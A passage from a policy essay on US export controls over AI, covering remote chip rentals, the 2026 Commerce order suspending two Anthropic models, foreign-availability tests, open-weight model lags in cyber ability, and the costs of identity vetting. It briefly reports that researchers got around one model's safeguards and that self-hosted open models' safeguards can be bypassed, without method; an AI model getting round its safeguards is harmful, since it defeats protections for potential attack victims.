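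A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of ten data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share work and data as a unified whole. Training one large model across ten sites would require such links, so the customer would probably exceed the threshold. The rule might not cover a customer who ran a separate copy of a finished model at each site, because the copies could run without those links.

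The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data centre in Japan buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it was not a party to the original export. Building American chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement. Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

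The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat. But the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, so a data centre relying on the exception has to know what its customer is running.

Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". A data centre that relied on the 2009 opinion could reasonably object if BIS now treated its past business as a violation. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

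The rule governs computing power and does not require a licence for ordinary queries to a model. The table shows the difference for a company headquartered in China, assuming that all the chips are in Japan and no other restriction applies.

| What the company does | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Has 1,000 H100s delivered to its own Japanese branch | The exporter needs a licence | The exporter needs a licence |
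| Rents 1,000 H100s in another firm's data centre | No licence, under BIS's older opinions | A party knowingly supplying or transferring the chips for this use needs a licence |
| Rents 100 H100s there | No licence, under the same opinions | No licence, if the data centre's total for such companies stays under the threshold |
| Sends ordinary queries to an American company's hosted model | No licence, under the same opinions | No change |

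The second and fourth rows could be hard to tell apart in some cases. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and answering a very large customer's queries might keep hundreds of chips busy. A government lawyer could argue that the customer was indirectly using those chips. The better reading is probably that a customer who buys answers has not rented a computer, because the customer cannot choose what software the computer runs.

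China's export law defines exports more broadly. Its regulations on technology trade have long treated technical services as a way of transferring technology abroad, alongside patents and trade secrets. In August 2020 China added personalised recommendation algorithms and some speech and text technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, which gave the government a say in any sale of TikTok. A Chinese official might therefore find it easier to argue that a service can be an export, though helping a foreign company build an algorithm is still different from letting its staff use one.

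### The letter of June 12

Five months before the data-centre rule, the US government used export law to restrict access to models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an individual licence before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

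This was an "is informed" letter, like those BIS sends to exporters. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online system and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026).

The letter cited two legal powers. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that an export control expert told Reuters Commerce had never used the 2018 provision before.

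Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials, in person or online, almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order's legal and factual basis (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On June 23 a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

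Lutnick partly relented on June 26. A second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the approved group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

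On June 30 a third letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about adding other partners, including foreign ones.

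Reports that Fable 5 returned on June 18 were wrong. Corsummit (2026) reported that it had come back with compulsory identity checks in some places and access controls based on nationality. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) had published a similar story but retracted it, noting that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on June 22. The June 26 letter also left the ban on Fable 5 in place, which would make little sense if the model had returned a week earlier. When Anthropic announced the July 1 return, it offered Fable 5 to users globally and did not mention nationality checks. The earlier reports may have mixed up several real policies, since Anthropic tightened its filters in June and had been asking some users for identity documents since April.

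### The case for the order

The government's best argument is the need for speed. An AI company cannot recall an answer after a customer has copied it, and people can share a way around safeguards within minutes. If officials believe that a foreign intelligence service may soon use such a method, a full technical review lasting several weeks could finish too late to prevent it. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) describes the suspension, on this view, as the conservative choice, in which the government stops access first and settles the technical questions later.

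Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the government assesses such risks itself. According to S&P Global (2026), he acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter but said the law did not require them to. He also pointed out that AI companies now know BIS can limit their models if they do not cooperate with the government before release. The president's June 2 executive order had made that cooperation voluntary.

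The worldwide scope also has some justification, because a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would have been easy to evade through the resellers and middlemen who already serve those countries. A Chinese intelligence officer, for example, could use an account opened by somebody in Brazil. But the same resellers could have used accounts opened by Americans, which the order did not restrict.

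### The case against it

Critics doubted that the government had the legal power to do this. Under the EAR, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology is an export only if it "releases" the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. A Fable user sees an answer but not the weights, design or source code, so it is hard to identify what technology Anthropic would have released.

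The government could respond that a customer can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough answers, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic itself had reported. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with software, where a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. The EAR still exclude object code from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation does not seem enough to make every answer controlled.

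Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The firm also considers it unprecedented to use a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner.

The critics have the stronger legal argument, at least for ordinary queries. The November rule, which covered remote access generally, somewhat supports their view because it attached the licence requirement to the movement and use of chips, which the EAR clearly cover. Lutnick withdrew the June order a week after the lawsuit began, before any court had ruled on it.

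The directive also drew complaints about fairness. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that other public models had the same abilities that worried the government. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. According to Axios, the administration says Anthropic failed to take the concerns seriously. These accounts conflict, and the government has not published the evidence that would help settle the dispute.

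The four House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice steps that the 2018 law requires for controls on emerging technology. Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected more generally to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic could not have looked up the point at which its model would need a licence, whereas a pump manufacturer can read the control list before designing a product.

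Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Neither an internet address nor a payment card shows citizenship, and checking passports would not have fully solved the problem. The EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States, although some news reports said the order covered them. Under that definition, a German engineer with a green card could use Fable 5 but a German colleague on a work visa could not, and their passports would look much the same. An American driving licence is even less useful, since foreign residents can usually get one.

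Business accounts were harder still. Suppose a software company in Boston has 40 engineers, six of them on visas, and has built Fable 5 into its code-checking tool. Every request reaches Anthropic through the same company key. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign staff may use a model indirectly through internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic would have had to rely on the company to block those six engineers, and on thousands of other companies to do the same.

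Exporters of controlled technology do sort staff this way. A laboratory can keep six people out of a locked room or a restricted folder because it knows who they are and has time to arrange it. Anthropic had to act within hours on a product that, by its own account, hundreds of millions of people could use. With several months, it could perhaps have required business customers to certify who would have access, but it would also have needed to collect citizenship or residence documents from ordinary subscribers.

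The June 26 letter avoided much of this difficulty by approving organisations along with their foreign employees. Anthropic only had to recognise an approved organisation's account, and each organisation could control its own staff. This resembled the application-based access that AI companies already offered for risky abilities, except that the government chose the customers. It worked for about a hundred large organisations, but officials could hardly draw up a list of Fable 5's public users.

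The final settlement did not require Anthropic to sort anyone by nationality. Anthropic trained a better filter against the reported bypass, and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before release.

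Filters burden a different set of users than a nationality rule would. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and this affects Americans as well as foreigners. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead, so an honest programmer gets a somewhat worse answer but keeps the service. A nationality rule would have spared Americans these blocked requests, but it would have shut out every foreign programmer and done nothing to stop a dangerous American.

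Commerce has kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* points out that the detailed terms of those commitments are not public. Customers who depend on the models therefore cannot judge how likely another shutdown is.

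## What vetting costs, and whether refused buyers can go elsewhere

Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026, but they could still download other capable open-weight models. Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone with suitable computers can run them without an account or an identity check. Exporters of machine tools and electronics have complained about similar alternatives for decades. If a refused buyer can get an equivalent item elsewhere, the refusal may protect nobody, and honest buyers still bear the burden of the checks.

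### The test of foreign availability

American export law has a formal "foreign availability" test for this complaint. Under Part 768 of the EAR (eCFR), an item meets the test if a country can actually obtain it from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality.

For a country such as China, foreign supply is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military potential. A workshop that builds two machines a year would probably not produce enough. To be of comparable quality, the foreign item must meet the control list's specification and resemble the American one in function, performance, service life and other key characteristics.

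A company or trade association can submit evidence that an item is available abroad, and BIS then investigates. If the Secretary of Commerce agrees, the United States may drop the licence requirement. The president can keep the control anyway on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to try to end the foreign supply. An exporter can also cite foreign availability to challenge a licence refusal. If the challenge succeeds, BIS approves only the items, countries and quantities in the claim.

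The test applies only to controls that serve national security, not to those that rest on foreign policy alone. President Clinton also exempted encryption products, many of them software, in 1996 because he believed exporting them could be harmful even when foreigners could get similar products elsewhere. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce may still consider foreign availability for these products but does not have to.

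Part 768 rests on a 1979 law that Congress mostly repealed in 2018. Under the replacement law's stated policy, the government should use export controls only after fully considering their economic impact, and only as far as necessary. The regulation is outdated. Its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004. Companies also seem to use it rarely. BIS's paperwork estimate, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, lists two respondents at 255 hours each. That is more than six weeks of full-time work, which a trade association can manage more easily than a small manufacturer.

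### The etching tools that China could already make

In the best-known recent case, SEMI, a trade association of chip-equipment makers, petitioned BIS in July 2014 about plasma etching tools, which carve circuit patterns into silicon. The trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor reported that the petition followed years of discussion and that SEMI had identified a Chinese manufacturer. BIS staff visited a Chinese company whose tools met the control-list specification and a chip factory that used a Chinese tool. In February 2015 BIS announced in the Federal Register (2015) that China could get enough comparable tools at home to make the control ineffective.

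BIS asked the State Department to propose that the Wassenaar Arrangement drop the entry. Later that year, BIS also made the tools eligible for a licence exception for civilian buyers. But it abolished the exception in 2020, partly because exporters could no longer easily tell civilian from military users in some countries. Since October 2022, BIS has issued a series of wider controls on chipmaking equipment to slow China's production of advanced chips.

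The later controls reflect the usual reply to foreign availability, that a control can be useful even if it only causes delay or raises costs. A Chinese factory with a local etching tool may still want a better American one, along with spare parts and engineers to maintain it. Refusing these may delay its next generation of chips by a year or two. But the refusal also gives the Chinese toolmaker a customer, whose money and feedback help it improve. A two-year delay now could therefore leave the United States with less influence later.

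### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most of the test is easy to apply to AI. A refused customer does not care whether the alternative is foreign, so American open-weight models count as well as Chinese ones. Quantity is hardly a constraint because anyone can copy published weights, though running them takes computing power. It is harder to decide whether an open model is good enough, which researchers usually measure by how long open models take to match the best closed ones.

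*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated the overall delay at about three months on December 3, 2026. The method uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on a common scale. It finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched the best open-weight model's score. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

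The delay was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the delay behind the strongest models in existence could be longer.

The delay in cybersecurity seems longer too. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an estimate by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

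Epoch's method, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes, combines many tests into one number. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability *C*, the test's difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

If a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50 percent. If *α*(*C* − *D*) is 1, it predicts 73 percent. Epoch chooses the value of *C* that brings the predictions closest to the model's actual scores. It added 34 cybersecurity tests for this index because its general index contained almost none. The cybersecurity index can rank models, but it cannot show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability, because Epoch scales both indexes to rise at the same overall pace.

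*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a delay of four to seven months in the institute's own tests. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was about four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated company-network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI had measured delays of six to ten months through most of 2025.

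Epoch made its estimate before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. About five months after the US government tried to keep Mythos 5 from foreigners, anyone could download a model that performed similarly on these tests.

These figures depend a lot on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the lag. The cybersecurity estimates are also a poor guide to biology, where the tests and the dangers are different.

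### Whom to vet when there is an alternative

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was already too late to keep strong hacking abilities from malicious users. Later evidence partly supports this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, working from security fixes that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

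Switching to an open-weight model does not cost more either. AISI put the price of one long attack simulation at about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and $46 with GLM-5.2. The safeguards on open-weight models also don't offer much protection. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But NIST (2026), the US standards agency, notes that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

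The best evidence for vetting comes from the months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says this gave defenders a head start of about five months before a comparable open-weight model arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells restricted access, and vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found. Still, defenders would have had no head start if everyone had received the model on the same day. The Firefox experiment suggests that they also need to deliver fixes quickly.

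These results favour vetting customers only for the strongest abilities. If the overall delay is three months, a person refused an ordinary account can download a model about as good as the best closed one of three months ago, so vetting everyone would mostly deny people abilities they could get elsewhere. Suppose the check also wrongly rejects 1 percent of honest people. In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts and 2,000 applicants for restricted abilities, vetting everyone would shut out about 10,000 honest people, while vetting only the applicants would shut out about 20.

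A provider that followed the logic of Part 768 would also stop restricting an ability once an open-weight model offered something comparable. It might reasonably wait a while, since a model can match another's score and still be less reliable in practice. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could keep an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A provider may also refuse to help a criminal because it does not want to take part, even if the criminal could get the same help elsewhere.

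Refusing dangerous customers also keeps an AI company from seeing what they do. Anthropic learned about the rocket project in Yemen because the group was using Claude. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would not have seen any of its activity.

Vetting could also affect the length of the delay. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as heavily as the US government alleges, refusing them access would slow the development of the open-weight models that make vetting less useful. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

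### What exporters and their customers pay

BIS estimates in many of its rules that filling in a licence application takes about half an hour, but waiting for the answer takes much longer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS had spent an average of 38 days on each application in fiscal 2023 and had denied 2 percent of nearly 38,000. Almost all of the waiting therefore fell on sales that BIS did not refuse. An official told Reuters that the backlog in 2025 was the longest in more than 30 years.

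The low denial rate doesn't prove that the system is wasteful. Some smugglers, such as Asher Karni, never apply, and some exporters drop a doubtful sale before BIS sees it. But a factory that needs a replacement part loses production while it waits, and it may order from a supplier in another country next time.

Much of an exporter's compliance spending does not depend on how much it sells. It has to classify its products, screen its customers, train its staff and keep records for five years. If this work requires one specialist who costs $100,000 a year, that is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but 5 percent for one with $2 million. The small company may share a consultant with others, leave the work to someone untrained or stop exporting controlled goods.

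Small customers of AI companies have a similar problem. Anthropic requires a business registration at least a year old, which a large security firm can easily provide but a firm that opened last month cannot. The new firm might have excellent staff, and its clients need protection as much as any other firm's.

Some sellers refuse buyers whom the law would let them supply. A 2019 Human Rights Watch report documented this among companies and banks dealing with Iran. American sanctions exempted humanitarian goods, but a European manufacturer had stopped supplying special dressings to Iranian patients with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister at a touch. The company could avoid all legal risk by leaving the Iranian market, and patients suffered as a result. This was a sanctions case, but an exporter of dual-use items can refuse a hospital in Lahore for the same reason.

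### Stored passports and anonymous users

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the next year. It found that the law had not clearly reduced illegal posts and had driven users to foreign websites, which did not have to check anyone.

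AI companies can use outside verifiers, as Anthropic does, to avoid storing passport images themselves. A specialist may have better security, but it also holds documents from many companies' customers, which makes it a more attractive target. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers had broken into an outside company that handled its customer support. The hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of them submitted to appeal decisions about the users' age.

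Deleting documents quickly is a better protection. A verifier that checks 5,000 people a day and keeps every image for three years could lose about 5.5 million images in a single theft, compared with 35,000 if it keeps them for a week. The verifier still has to keep some record, or a banned customer could verify the same passport again. It could keep a scrambled version of the passport number, made with a secret key that it stores separately. Scrambling without a key would not be enough, because a computer can quickly try all one billion possible values of a nine-digit number.

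Some people have no acceptable identity document. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official proof of identity. Many of them do not use AI, but the problem also affects refugees whose passports have expired and people whose country's documents the verifier does not accept. A provider could instead accept confirmation from a university or employer, but this would take more staff time and would not help someone who works alone.

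Identity checks can endanger journalists and dissidents by creating a record that connects their names with their questions. A reporter investigating corruption might ask a model to explain leaked bank records. If the provider has the reporter's passport and stores the conversation, a hacker or a court order could expose both. David Kaye, then the United Nations' expert on freedom of expression, recommended in 2015 that governments not require people to identify themselves to use online services. Leaving ordinary use free of identity checks is the most practical answer. Reporters who need more privacy can run an open-weight model on their own computer, though a model small enough for a laptop will be weaker than the best ones.

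Tiers help less with people who need restricted abilities and have good reasons to hide their identities. An exiled activist may want to analyse spyware from a government that still threatens relatives at home. An established human rights organisation could apply on the activist's behalf without disclosing the name. The provider would then trust the organisation to vet its own people, much as the Commerce Department did with approved organisations' foreign employees in June 2026.

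Nationality rules can be especially hard on people they weren't meant to exclude. A Russian passport holder in Berlin may work for a Russian state company or be a journalist who fled Moscow, and the passport doesn't show which. A provider could reduce this unfairness by stating its reason for a refusal and accepting other evidence, such as a residence permit or an employment contract. This would also reduce the kind of guesswork that surrounded the Russian users' blocked accounts. The provider may have to withhold some details so that smugglers don't learn how to pass, but it can at least tell an honest applicant which fact it doubts.

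### Who pays for a mistake

The law punishes an exporter much more for making an unlawful sale than for refusing a lawful one. Suppose a sale would earn a profit of $10,000, but an unlawful sale would cost the exporter $1 million in fines and legal fees. If the chance that the buyer is dishonest is *p*, the expected loss is $1 million × *p*, which exceeds the profit when *p* is above 1 percent. An exporter that follows this calculation could turn away 98 honest buyers to avoid two smugglers. The honest buyers usually cannot make the exporter pay for their lost time.

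An AI company usually vets by its own choice, so its incentives are different:

| Mistake | Exporter | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a dangerous customer | May pay large fines or lose the right to export | Usually pays no fine, but may face bad publicity, lawsuits or new government demands |
| Refuses an honest customer | Loses the profit on the sale | Loses a subscription, which may be worth less than a careful review |

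Nobody routinely fines AI companies for serving dangerous customers, so a company may check too little, especially if a competitor accepts customers without checks. The victims of a cyberattack bear most of the harm, and the company may never learn that its model helped the attacker.

The same company may also be careless about refusing honest people, even though a customer's account may contain months of work or support a small business. If a subscription costs $20 a month and a reviewer costs $40 an hour, half an hour on an appeal uses up a month's revenue, so it is cheaper to close the account and ignore the complaint. A promise of appeal is therefore more credible if the provider publishes how many appeals it receives, how long they take and how often it reverses a decision.

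A legal duty to vet would reduce the temptation to check too little, but heavy fines could make AI companies as cautious as the bandage manufacturer. Lawmakers could limit this by penalising companies for skipping required checks rather than for every dangerous customer who passes them. They could also require companies to give refused applicants a reason and a timely appeal.
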